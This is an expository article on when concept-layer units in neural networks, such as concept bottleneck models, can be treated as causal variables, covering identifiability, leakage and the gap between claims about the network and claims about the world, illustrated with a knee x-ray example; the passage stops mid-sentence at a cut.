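# When a learned concept counts as a causal variable: identifiability conditions for concept layers

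## Concept layers, causal variables and identifiability

A concept layer is a layer of a neural network whose units stand for things a person can name, such as "bone spurs" in an x-ray or "yellow belly" in a photograph of a bird. The network makes its prediction through those units, so a user can read off the concepts and ask how the prediction would change if one of them had a different value. Researchers in concept-based models, causal inference and the philosophy of intervention disagree about whether the answers are causal, and whether they concern the network or the thing in the picture. Understanding the disagreement requires some background on the networks, on causal models, and on what it means for data to determine which variables a model has found.

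### Two architectures

A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. People find it easy to interpret because each coefficient gives the contribution of one input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to keep that property in a deep network. They let the coefficients depend on the input, and they replaced raw inputs such as pixels with a small number of learned concepts:

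output = r₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + rₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

Here x is the input, hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present in it, and rᵢ(x) is a relevance score for that concept on that particular input. One part of the network computes the concepts and another computes the scores. The explanation of a prediction is simply the list of concept values with their scores. (The design also allows some combinations other than a plain sum, provided each concept's contribution stays separate.)

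The training loss is the sum of the prediction error, a stability penalty and a reconstruction error. The stability penalty compares the gradient of the output with the gradient that would result if the relevance scores were constants, which pushes the network to behave like a linear model near each input. The reconstruction error measures how badly a decoder rebuilds the input from the concepts. Training uses no concept labels. A person names the units afterwards by looking at the training examples that activate each one most strongly. On handwritten digits, for instance, one unit seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens.

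*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts with named concepts instead. Each training example consists of an input x, human labels c for a fixed list of concepts, and a target y. A concept extractor g maps the input to predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a prediction head f maps those values to the output, ŷ = f(ĉ). The head has no other input, so the model lacks the second route from input to output that the relevance scores provide in a self-explaining network.

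For one training example, the loss in its "joint" version is

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

that is, the error on the target plus λ times the summed errors on the concepts. A large λ holds the units close to their labels, and a small one lets them drift wherever the target error is lowest. Koh and colleagues also tried training the extractor first and then fitting the head to its predictions (the "sequential" version), and training the head on the true labels with no contact between the two parts (the "independent" version).

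One of their tests used 36,369 data points from a study of knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists had scored ten concepts, including joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, and the target was a four-level grade of severity. The joint model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 on the grade, against 0.441 for a standard network trained without concepts, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy there. The bottleneck also made it possible to correct a wrongly predicted concept at test time by replacing its value with the true one and rerunning the head. Correcting two concepts brought the error down from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set very low, corrections made the error slightly worse, because its units did not line up well with the concepts they were named after.

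Koh and colleagues call a correction an "intervention". *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word, applying it to any edit of the predicted concept values, including edits that reflect only what the user believes. The word has a stricter meaning in causal modelling.

### A knee x-ray model that predicts pain

Suppose a hospital trains a concept bottleneck model on knee x-rays with two concepts, "joint-space narrowing" (J) and "bone spurs" (B), and the target "pain" (Y). This is a simplified version of the osteoarthritis model, with pain replacing the severity grade as the target. Radiologists use narrowing and spurs directly when they assign the grade, so those concepts are related to the grade partly by definition. Pain is a separate outcome for the patient, which the narrowed joint may or may not cause.

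### Structural causal models and the three levels

A structural causal model consists of some variables of interest, some noise variables with a probability distribution, and one equation for each variable of interest that computes it from its direct causes and its noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, set out the definition in full. One possible model of the patient, with age (A) added, would be:

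- A := U_A
- J := m_J(A, U_J)
- B := m_B(A, J, U_B)
- Y := m_Y(J, B, U_Y)

Each line is a mechanism. The sign ":=" shows the direction of causation, so age helps to produce narrowing but narrowing has no effect on age. The definition also assumes that each mechanism stays the same unless someone intervenes on that mechanism, an assumption that will cause considerable trouble later.

An intervention replaces the mechanism of a chosen variable and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, do(J = 0) replaces the second line with J := 0. Spurs and pain still follow their own equations, so they may change as a result, but age cannot. This is a perfect intervention because it cuts J off from its causes. A soft intervention would give J a different equation that might still contain age.

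The same model answers questions at three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl was the first to study systematically:

- Association, P(Y | J = 1): how common is pain among patients who have narrowing?
- Intervention, P(Y | do(J = 1)): how common would pain be if something narrowed everybody's joint space?
- Counterfactual: this patient has narrowing and pain; would the pain be there if the narrowing were not?

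An association can have the opposite sign from the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients tend to survive, and they tend to show a symptom that leads doctors to prescribe a certain drug. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, so the drug appears to help. But survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and survival that makes them correlate whatever the drug itself does. The counterfactual level concerns what would have happened to particular people. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

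The gap between intervention and counterfactual is harder to see, because no experiment can reveal it. Let C be a concept that is either 0 or 1, say narrowing, and let U be a fair coin that C does not influence. Suppose pain, Y, follows one of two equations. If Y = U, narrowing has no effect on anyone. If Y = C xor U, pain occurs when exactly one of C and U equals 1, so narrowing changes the outcome for every patient, bringing pain to half of them and removing it from the other half.

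| | Y = U | Y = C xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pain under do(C = 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of pain under do(C = 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A patient with C = 1 and Y = 1, had C been 0 | still in pain | no pain |

The last row follows from inferring the coin's value, U, from what we observe about the patient. Under Y = U, a patient in pain must have U = 1, so they would be in pain at any value of C. Under Y = C xor U, a patient with narrowing and pain must have U = 0, so setting C = 0 gives Y = 0. A randomised trial of any size would show 50% pain in both arms under either equation. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits the example to Pearl, in the form of a bet on a coin toss.

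*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) shows how fast the ambiguity grows. With n such pairs, each with its own hidden choice between the two equations, there are 2ⁿ possible models. They all agree on what happens when anyone fixes any set of variables to any values, but each gives a different set of counterfactual answers. Twenty pairs produce about a million models that no experiment of this kind can tell apart. This matters for concept layers because people usually want them to provide counterfactual explanations of one case, such as "without the narrowing, the prediction for this patient would have been different".

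### Identifiability

Even association-level data may leave a model's parameters open. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, apply the usual definition to concept models. Write P_θ for the distribution of data that a model with parameters θ generates. A class of models is identifiable if different parameters always generate different distributions:

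P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′

A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. A bell curve with an unknown mean and variance is identifiable, but it stops being so if its mean is written as a + b, with a and b as separate parameters. Setting a = 1 and b = 2 then gives the same distribution as a = 2 and b = 1, so no amount of data could distinguish them. The question of identifiability therefore comes before any question about sample size.

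Often the strict version is too much to ask, and a looser one will do. Let θ ~ θ′ mean that two parameter settings differ only by changes from some agreed list. The model is identifiable up to those changes if

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′

For hidden variables behind images, the list nearly always includes relabelling and one-to-one rescaling. Suppose that the width of the joint space and the size of the spurs are hidden causal variables, and that an unknown mixing function turns them into pixels. Someone who measures the spurs in inches instead of millimetres, and adjusts the mixing function to convert back, gets the same images. Someone who swaps the order of the two variables does too. So without labels or other knowledge of names and units, the most that the images can deliver is

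Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j)) for every j

where the Z* are the true variables, the Z are the learned ones, π is a reordering and each ψⱼ is a one-to-one function of a single number. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, give the condition in this form. Other researchers call the same thing "disentanglement", as in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025). There is also a weaker guarantee that recovers groups of variables and leaves the members of each group mixed together.

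Suppose a patient has a joint space of 4 mm and a spur of 2 mm. A learned layer with Z₁ = 3 × spur and Z₂ = −(joint space) gives the values (6, −4). The condition requires only that each unit track one feature of the knee, so this layer meets it despite the swapped order, the changed scale and the reversed sign. A layer with Z₁ = joint space + spur and Z₂ = joint space − spur gives (6, 2) and fails the condition, because each unit mixes the two features. Simple arithmetic still recovers both measurements, but raising Z₁ from 6 to 8 while holding Z₂ at 2 changes both of them, to a joint space of 5 mm and a spur of 3 mm.

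A good fit to the data cannot always rule out such mixtures. If the true variables are two independent standard normals, their sum and difference (each divided by √2) are too, and a suitable mixing function can produce the same images from them. Theorems about hidden variables therefore need something extra, such as data from before and after one mechanism changes.

### Claims about the network and claims about the world

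Two statements about the knee model are easy to run together:

- Changing the "narrowing" unit changes the network's output.
- Changing the narrowing in the patient's knee changes the patient's pain.

The statement about the unit is a network claim. It concerns a causal model that runs from x to ĉ to ŷ, whose equations are the network's weights. Anyone with access to the network can test it by editing the unit and rerunning the head, but correlation alone does not establish it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bird classifier in which a "red plumage" unit lights up for every cardinal while "has crest" drives the prediction. The statement about the patient's knee is a world claim. It concerns mechanisms in the patient's body, so editing the network cannot test it.

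Koh and colleagues are careful to say that they study changes to a predicted concept within the model, "not on that concept in reality", and they give an example where the two have different effects. Suppose arthritis causes swelling. The output of a head that predicts arthritis from swelling will change strongly when a user edits the swelling unit, and correcting that unit may well improve accuracy. But inducing swelling in a patient would not give the patient arthritis.

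The world claim can also be true when the network claim is false. Narrowing might cause pain, but if spurs nearly always accompany it in the training data, the head could put all its weight on the spurs unit and none on the narrowing unit.

The two kinds of claim also differ in how far up the three levels a user can get. In an ordinary network with no randomness at test time, a user can compute a counterfactual about the network by holding the input fixed, changing one unit and rerunning the head. No one can rerun a patient this way, so the problem in the coin example arises only for claims about the world. A trial of some treatment for narrowing could show no average effect, and it would still be unclear whether narrowing caused a particular patient's pain.

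### Three candidate conditions

The literature contains three main candidates for what would justify drawing a conclusion about narrowed joints from a fact about the narrowing unit.

One requirement is correct labels. The unit represents the state of the joint only if the radiologist's label describes the joint correctly and the unit's value matches the label. Training on labels does not guarantee this. Fokkema and colleagues point out that a unit trained on them can still carry information beyond its concept, which researchers call leakage.

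Another condition is that no unmeasured variable affects both the concept and the outcome. For example, an old injury might wear down the cartilage, which narrows the joint space, and also damage a nerve, which causes pain. Narrowing would then be correlated with pain, and a head trained on such patients would give narrowing a large weight even if it caused no pain.

The remaining candidate is that the mechanisms can change one at a time. The expression do(J = 0) describes a knee in which the joint space is normal and everything else follows its usual equations. Perhaps no treatment produces such a knee. Joint replacement, for example, restores the space but also removes the spurs. If no treatment changes the space alone, it is unclear what the effect of narrowing alone refers to.

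Five views give these conditions different weight:

- On the network view, which Rountree and colleagues develop, a concept unit is a causal variable of the network and labels serve to name it, while the other two conditions hold by construction, since nothing else feeds the head and an engineer can set any unit alone.
- On the label view, correct labels are enough to make a unit stand for its concept, and common causes and separate changes are problems for whoever studies the knee.
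- On the recovery view, which comes from causal representation learning (the search for hidden causal variables in raw data), labels are dispensable up to relabelling and rescaling, but the usual theorems assume away unmeasured common causes and many of them rely on mechanisms that change separately.
- On the real-actions view of Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, correct labels leave the main question open, and claims about common causes and separate changes cannot be tested until someone specifies which actions in the world count as which interventions in the model.
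- On the one-question view, for which Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, provide the formal tools, the strength of each condition depends on the question: a one-to-one rescaling of narrowing is good enough for someone who wants to adjust for it as a confounder, but too loose for someone who wants its average effect on pain.

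## The concept layer as a causal variable of the network

The network view is the narrowest of the five, since it treats a concept unit as a cause only of the network's own output. The idea is older than concept bottleneck models. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) proposed explaining a deep network with a causal model of how it operates, built from concepts that people understand and allowing users to make any intervention they want.

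The best argument for the view is a comparison with medicine. A researcher who wants to know whether narrowing causes pain has to guess at the mechanisms in the body, look for a treatment that changes the narrowing and little else, and consider whether an old injury caused both. It is much easier to find out whether the narrowing unit affects the network's output. The mechanisms are the weights, a user can set the unit to any exact value, and no hidden common cause can act on both the unit and the output, because the head takes only the concepts as input.

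The head that puts all its weight on spurs will still tend to give higher outputs for patients with high narrowing values, since the same x-rays usually show both. So in passively collected data, the x-ray acts as a common cause of the narrowing unit and the output. But if a user changes the narrowing unit and leaves the spurs unit alone, the output correctly stays the same, because this head gives narrowing no weight.

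### A wrapper with no way round the concepts

Rountree and colleagues build an architecture around this argument. They take a network that already does a task well, freeze its weights, and attach a concept layer and a new prediction head to its last hidden layer. The result is a chain:

X → Z → M → Ŷ

X is the input, Z is the frozen network's internal representation, M is the concept layer and Ŷ is the output. There is no arrow from Z to Ŷ, so anything in the input that affects the output must pass through the concepts. Each concept is represented by a vector instead of a single number. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in this case.

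They measure effects with methods from mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that divides a treatment's effect among the intermediate variables it passes through. Two of its assumptions matter here.

Ignorability means that, once we know the input X, the concept layer's actual value M gives no further information about what the output would be if the layer were set to another value. Researchers have to argue for this in a medical study, but for the wrapper we can prove it briefly. When a user sets the concept layer to m, the output is Ŷ(m) = h(m, U), where h is the head and U is any randomness in the head itself. M depends only on X and on randomness further upstream. If U is independent of all that, Ŷ(m) is independent of M given X. If the head also received Z directly, this proof would no longer work as it stands, because random variation in Z could then affect both M and the output.

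Positivity means, roughly, that the alternative values we ask about could occur. This condition is harder to satisfy because an ordinary concept extractor is deterministic, so a given x-ray produces exactly one set of concept values. During training, Rountree and colleagues use a generative model, fitted to the concept vectors, to supply plausible alternative vectors for the same input with one label flipped. During testing, they use concept vectors from similar real inputs.

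They also add causal terms to the training loss. The main ones are:

- Necessity: if a concept is absent, swapping its vector for one that would signal its presence should leave the output unchanged.
- Sufficiency: starting from a layer of zeros, the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the total change from the all-zero output.

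The necessity term trains the head to ignore a concept vector that indicates presence whenever the concept is labeled absent. This is meant to stop the network from using the slots of absent concepts to carry other information.

Rountree and colleagues' main experiment uses a flight simulator in which one aircraft follows another. The frozen network outputs pitch and roll commands, and the wrapper has four concepts in two pairs: lead or lag pursuit (whether the nose points ahead of or behind the other aircraft) and climb or dive. Exactly one concept in each pair is active at any moment. They take similar test inputs with different labels, swap their concept vectors one group at a time, and record how much of the change in output each vector accounts for.

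The active concepts carried 94.5% of the effect, compared with 50.0% in an earlier wrapper by Kenny and colleagues. Two of the four concepts are active at a time, so equal shares would give 50%. Yet the earlier wrapper predicted its concepts nearly as accurately (91% and 98% on the two pairs, compared with 96% and 99% for the new wrapper), and its error on the controls was about the same. So we can learn very little from concept accuracy about whether the output depends on the right concepts. Most of the improvement seems to come from the architecture, because the new wrapper still reached 88.1% without the causal losses.

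In a further test, which supports the same point more strongly, Rountree and colleagues added a "placebo" concept. They do not define it, but it presumably has no bearing on flying. Without the causal losses, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect, while the network still predicted the four real concepts about as accurately as before. With the causal losses, the placebo's share fell to 28.2%, which is much better but still high for a placebo.

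The network view seems useful here because it took interventions on the layer to find the problem. A user who only compared the concept values with their labels would have found nothing wrong.

### Concepts that affect other concepts

In the wrapper, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds the output directly and no concept feeds another. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction. Its network learns a directed graph over the concepts and the target, and computes each variable from its parents in the graph and some information from the input. When a user fixes a concept, the network cuts the arrows into it and recomputes everything downstream. Setting "smoking" to false could then change "lung disease" as well as the predicted insurance premium, whereas an ordinary bottleneck model would leave the lung-disease unit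 unchanged.

Dominici and colleagues warn against reading such a graph as a description of causes in the world. To separate claims about the network from claims about the world, they distinguish causal opacity (the difficulty of understanding the causal structure behind a model's decisions) from causal discovery (the search for causal mechanisms in the world). For example, a model might predict heart attacks by inferring smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking. The graph "lung cancer → smoking → heart attack" would then describe the model correctly, although lung cancer does not cause smoking.

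A concept's effects in the model can be very different from its effects in the world. One of the paper's examples uses a model trained on photographs of celebrities to examine what would change if a certain person wore lipstick. The model also switches on "attractive" and "heavy makeup". This is useful to know about the model, particularly for someone checking it for bias, but in the world, putting on lipstick does not cause a person to wear the rest of the makeup.

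Their most distinctive result comes from a blocking test, which applies when one variable in the graph affects another through intermediate concepts. The test fixes the intermediate concepts, changes the first variable, and measures how much of its effect on the second remains. In their models 0% remained on all four datasets, compared with 98% to 100% in ordinary bottleneck models. This more or less follows from the design, because the network has no other path for the effect to take, so the experiment mainly confirms that the implementation behaves as the graph implies. Blocking is still useful for removing an unwanted influence from a model, and accuracy was only slightly lower (78.2% on the celebrity photographs, against 79.0% for an ordinary bottleneck model).

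### Leakage

Leakage is the reason to doubt an assumption the argument has made so far, that setting the narrowing unit is equivalent, within the network, to setting narrowing.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, credit the discovery of leakage to Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), and explain it with an example. Suppose an animal classifier has the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. During joint training, the extractor can learn to give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" when the picture shows a cat, and the reverse when it shows a dog. Both predictions are still correct, because both concepts are present and have high probabilities. But the head can now distinguish cats from dogs by comparing the two probabilities, even though both animals have fur and a tail.

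An obvious remedy is to pass only zeros and ones to the head. Havasi and colleagues call these hard concepts, as opposed to soft concepts, which are probabilities. Hard concepts stop this kind of leakage, but they also lower accuracy whenever the named concepts leave out something relevant to the target. To win the accuracy back, Havasi and colleagues add some unnamed units as a side-channel. They also propose a completeness score,

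C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score is the share of the available information about the target y that the named concepts c contain, and a low score is a sign that important concepts are missing. For the network view the side-channel is a mixed blessing, because it reopens a route from the input to the output that avoids the named concepts. Havasi and colleagues do not offer their model as a causal one in any case. They use it to correct wrong concept values and say that it cannot support counterfactuals.

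Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to the training objective. Let Zⱼ be a unit and Cⱼ the concept it is named after. Training the unit to predict the concept increases their mutual information, I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ), which makes the unit *sufficient*, meaning that it contains all the information about the concept. But the objective doesn't make the unit *minimal*, meaning that it contains no other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

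A small example may help. Suppose half of the patients have narrowing (C = 1), and half, independently, have a surgical pin in the knee that shows up on the x-ray (P = 1). The pin is not on the list of concepts. Let the narrowing unit take the value

Z = 2C + P

so that it is 0 or 1 without narrowing and 2 or 3 with it. Anyone who puts a threshold at 1.5 will recover the radiologist's label every time, so the unit's concept accuracy is 100%. But the unit also reveals whether there is a pin, because its value is odd when there is one. Suppose the head gives 2 points of pain for narrowing and 3 for a pin.

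Now take a patient with both narrowing and a pin, whose unit is at 3 and whose predicted pain is 5. A user who wants to remove the narrowing could set the unit to 1, which would lower the prediction to 3, or to 0, which would lower it to 0 because that removes the pin too. The concept "no narrowing" doesn't determine which value to use. Almudévar and colleagues note that, in practice, users of concept bottleneck models represent "absent" by the 5th percentile of the unit's values and "present" by the 95th. Here the 5th percentile is 0, so a user following this standard method would attribute all 5 points to narrowing when the right figure is 2.

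The condition that rules this out is

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

or in words, once we know the concept's label, the unit gives no further information about the input. In the example this quantity is one bit, which is exactly the information about the pin. Almudévar and colleagues push it towards zero by adding a penalty to the loss. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is

γ · Σⱼ (zⱼ − t(cⱼ))²

where zⱼ is the unit's value and t(cⱼ) is a fixed target, +3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Every x-ray with narrowing then has the same target value, so the unit pays a price for distinguishing between those with pins and those without. It also becomes clear what value to use for "no narrowing", namely −3. The weight γ controls the strength of the penalty.

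To test the idea, they withheld some attributes from the concept list and measured how much information about them the concept layer still carried. The leakage figures below give the average share of uncertainty about a withheld attribute that the layer removes beyond what the concept labels remove.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary model | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
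|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (an object in a coloured room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the Shapes3D row, the task is to name an object's shape, but the only labelled concepts are its colour and size, which are almost no help. The ordinary model still got every shape right, using units named after colours and sizes. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among the four shapes. Almudévar and colleagues argue that we should not regard this fall as a loss, because the extra accuracy came from information that those units were not supposed to contain. That seems right for anyone who wants explanations, though a hospital might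 reasonably prefer a more accurate model.

On CIFAR-10, the remedy removed hardly any of the leakage and lowered accuracy by three points. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the leakage score dropped to 2.5% while task accuracy stayed at 100%. The score covers the colours of the walls and floor, so the units had lost most of that information, but they must still have carried the shape. A low leakage score for the tested attributes is therefore weak evidence about the others.

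The narrowing unit in the example is still a causal variable of the network. Changing it from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 0, and the proof of ignorability still holds. However, a claim about the unit's effect does not justify a claim about the effect of narrowing. A defender of the network view can reply that the label was only ever a name, but people want these explanations because of the names, and an explanation that mentions unit 7 is not much use to a radiologist.

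By this standard, the wrapper of Rountree and colleagues leaks by design, because the direction of each concept vector is meant to carry information beyond the concept's presence or absence. The network depends on this information. When they reduced each vector to a single number, the network predicted the concepts about as well as before (96.2% versus 96.4% on the lead/lag pair), but its error on the controls rose from 0.123 to 0.412.

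This also affects how we should interpret the 94.5%. To score "lead pursuit" on inputs labeled "lead" and "climb", Rountree and colleagues compare them with inputs labeled "lead" and "dive". The "lead" label is the same in both sets, so any effect that passes through the lead vector must come from something in it other than the label. The lead vector carried far more of the effect in that comparison than the lag vector did. The result is good evidence that the slots of absent concepts carry little of the effect, but it is not evidence that the slots of active concepts contain only what their names suggest.

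The concept graph models have a similar weakness. They represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and compute both from the input, so switching a concept to "present" passes on different content for different images. The design comes from the concept embedding model, an earlier architecture that Almudévar and colleagues did test. On MPI3D its leakage was 43.2%, higher than the 35.0% of a network trained without concepts, although on Shapes3D it leaked slightly less than an ordinary bottleneck model.

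### Settings that never occur in training

Even a unit with no leakage can give meaningless answers if a user sets it to a value that makes no sense alongside the others. Suppose that in the training data narrowing and spurs always occur together, and that the pain score is 8 when both are present and 0 when neither is. Two heads fit these data perfectly:

- Head 1: ŷ = 8 × narrowing
- Head 2: ŷ = 4 × narrowing + 4 × spurs

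When a user asks what would happen to a patient with both if the narrowing went away, the first head outputs 0 and the second outputs 4. Each answer is correct for its own head. But the data had no influence on which head the training produced. That may have depended on the starting weights, and a second training run could give the hospital a different explanation with exactly the same accuracy.

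This is the positivity condition again, in a form that the network's architecture cannot guarantee. It is easy to overlook because an engineer can set any unit alone, and the prediction head returns a number for any input, even where there are no data. Someone who estimates a drug's effect in a group of patients who never received it, by contrast, will soon notice that the data are missing.

The problem gets worse quickly as concepts are added. The bird dataset has 112 yes-or-no concepts and 200 species, and every picture of a species has the same concept labels. So the training labels contain at most 200 of about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations. Turning off "yellow belly" for one bird may well produce a combination that no bird in the data has.

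On the control tasks, Rountree and colleagues exchange mutually exclusive concepts as a pair, so that no test involves an aircraft that is both climbing and diving, and they make a comparison only if there are at least 100 test inputs on each side. The bird data contain too few pairs of inputs that differ in the right way for this method, so there they set each concept to "absent" in turn. The active concepts accounted for 91.3% of the effect in their architecture and 41.6% in an ordinary bottleneck model, but both figures come from combinations of concepts that the heads may never have received in training.

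Another option is to train the head on artificial settings. The sufficiency and independence losses do this by evaluating the aircraft network with one concept switched on and the rest at zero, which never happens in flight. This training constrains the head's response to "climb and nothing else", but the response then follows from a design choice, the requirement that contributions add up, and depends little on the flight data.

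### Which evidence supports which claim

The network view therefore supports some claims much better than others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), sorts these claims by applying Pearl's three levels to studies of large language models. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains the relevant information, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on prompts like those tested. Neither result establishes that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might also produce refusals.

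For the knee model, their scheme gives roughly the following:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The narrowing unit matches the radiologists' labels on new x-rays | The unit predicts the label | Whether the head uses the unit |
| Setting the unit changes the average output over many x-rays | The unit affects the output on x-rays of that kind | Whether narrowing or something else in the unit is responsible |
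| Setting the unit on one x-ray, with the other units fixed, lowers the output | This prediction depended on this unit | Whether other predictions do |
| The unit also carries almost no information beyond the label | This prediction depended on the network's "narrowing" concept | Whether narrowing causes the patient's pain |

In the placebo experiment, the evidence in the first row is excellent, but the claim "the head uses these concepts" is almost entirely false. Leakage is the gap between the third row and the last. Joshi and colleagues describe the same gap in language models. Adding a direction to the activations may make a model more polite, but that direction may mix politeness with several other things.

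Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers claim more than their methods support. In a pilot study of 50 papers containing 186 claims about the insides of models, 53.5% of the claims used wording that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence. A typical example is saying that a model "encodes" something when the researcher has only predicted it from the activations. The figure fell to 47% when cases that rested on conventional phrases were excluded. Language models did most of the coding, with some human checking, and seven of them agreed only moderately with one another, so the result is no more precise than "about half". Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording and that the underlying findings may be sound.

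They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in language models without controlled supervision. A concept layer is an easier case, because a user can rerun the head on the same x-ray. But their condition that a counterfactual must specify what stays fixed still applies. Suppose a patient has narrowing and spurs, and a user sets the narrowing unit to "absent". In an ordinary bottleneck model, the spurs unit keeps its value. In a concept graph model with an arrow from narrowing to spurs, the spurs value may drop too, and the predicted pain with it. The two networks can therefore differ on what the prediction would have been without the narrowing, even if their outputs match on every x-ray in the data.

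## Whether correct labels are enough

The network view doesn't settle whether a unit stands for the concept it is named after, and the label view addresses that question. On the label view, a unit stands for narrowing if its value matches what a competent radiologist would write down, and we can establish this without knowing the causes or effects of narrowing.

A thermometer measures temperature because somebody calibrated it, whether or not anyone understands how heat affects the object being measured. Even a trial of a treatment for narrowed joints would rely on radiologists' scores to find out whose joints had changed. If the scores are good enough for the trial, a unit that reproduces them should be good enough for an explanation, but training makes a unit match the labels only under certain conditions.

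### What training on labels recovers

Take a yes-or-no concept C and a unit that outputs a probability q. The usual loss is −log q if the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) if it is 0. Among x-rays that look the same to the network, suppose radiologists label a fraction p as narrowed. The average loss on those x-rays, and its slope, are

L(q) = −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

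The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training therefore gives

g(x) = P(C = 1 | X = x)

for inputs x of the kind in the training set. (If radiologists give a score and the loss is the squared error, the unit learns the average score instead.)

This guarantee is useful, but it is weaker than "the unit measures narrowing". C is the radiologist's label, so if something about the patient sways the radiologist, the unit will learn that as well. X is the whole image, so the unit can also use features other than the joint space. Suppose 90% of patients with spurs have narrowing, compared with 10% of patients without spurs, and on some x-rays the joint space is too blurred to see. On those x-rays, the best output is 0.9 if there are spurs and 0.1 if there are none. A perfectly trained narrowing unit will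 therefore respond to spurs, and erasing them from the image would lower the unit's output. This is sensible for a diagnostic tool, but it means the unit is not an exclusive measurement of narrowing, i.e. one that depends on narrowing and on no other causal variable.

If the images are clear, p is always 0 or 1 and this problem disappears. The restriction to inputs like those in the training set still applies.

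### Attributes that always occur together

Suppose narrowing and spurs coincide in every training x-ray. We saw that this leaves the prediction head undetermined, and it does the same to the concept extractor. Two of the four combinations never occur, so the labels only require the narrowing unit to be 0 when both attributes are absent and 1 when both are present. Four yes-or-no functions of the attributes do that:

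| Narrowing | Spurs | In training? | Narrowing | Spurs | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the last four columns could be a "narrowing" unit with 100% concept accuracy. A million more x-rays of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Fokkema and colleagues give a non-medical example, in which a model trained on pictures from Switzerland learns to associate the concept "cow" with mountains.

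With k yes-or-no attributes, of whose 2ᵏ combinations s occur in training, the number of functions that fit perfectly is

2^(2ᵏ − s)

Even if the data contain 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations of ten attributes, 2²⁴, or about 17 million, functions still fit the labels. A network is much more likely to learn some of these than others, and it may often learn the right one. But that preference comes from the architecture and the training procedure, not the labels.

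Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, also conclude that with a flexible extractor, ruling out every wrong solution requires, in the worst case, labels on all possible combinations of concepts. This is infeasible for the 112 bird concepts. They suggest limiting what the extractor can learn, for instance by processing each object in a picture separately, so that a label for one object applies to every combination it appears in. This works well for a picture of two handwritten digits. For the knee, someone could crop the x-ray so that the narrowing unit receives only the gap between the bones, but it would be hard to guarantee that the crop never contains any trace of a spur.

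### When only the target has labels

Concept labels are expensive, so researchers in neuro-symbolic AI usually train on target labels instead. Their systems combine a learned concept extractor with a fixed logical rule that turns concepts into a prediction. They hope that an extractor that always leads to the right prediction must have learned the right concepts.

The simplest counterexample uses the rule Y = C₁ xor C₂. Suppose the extractor learns both concepts inverted, so that it outputs 1 − C₁ and 1 − C₂. Inverting both leaves the question of whether they differ unchanged:

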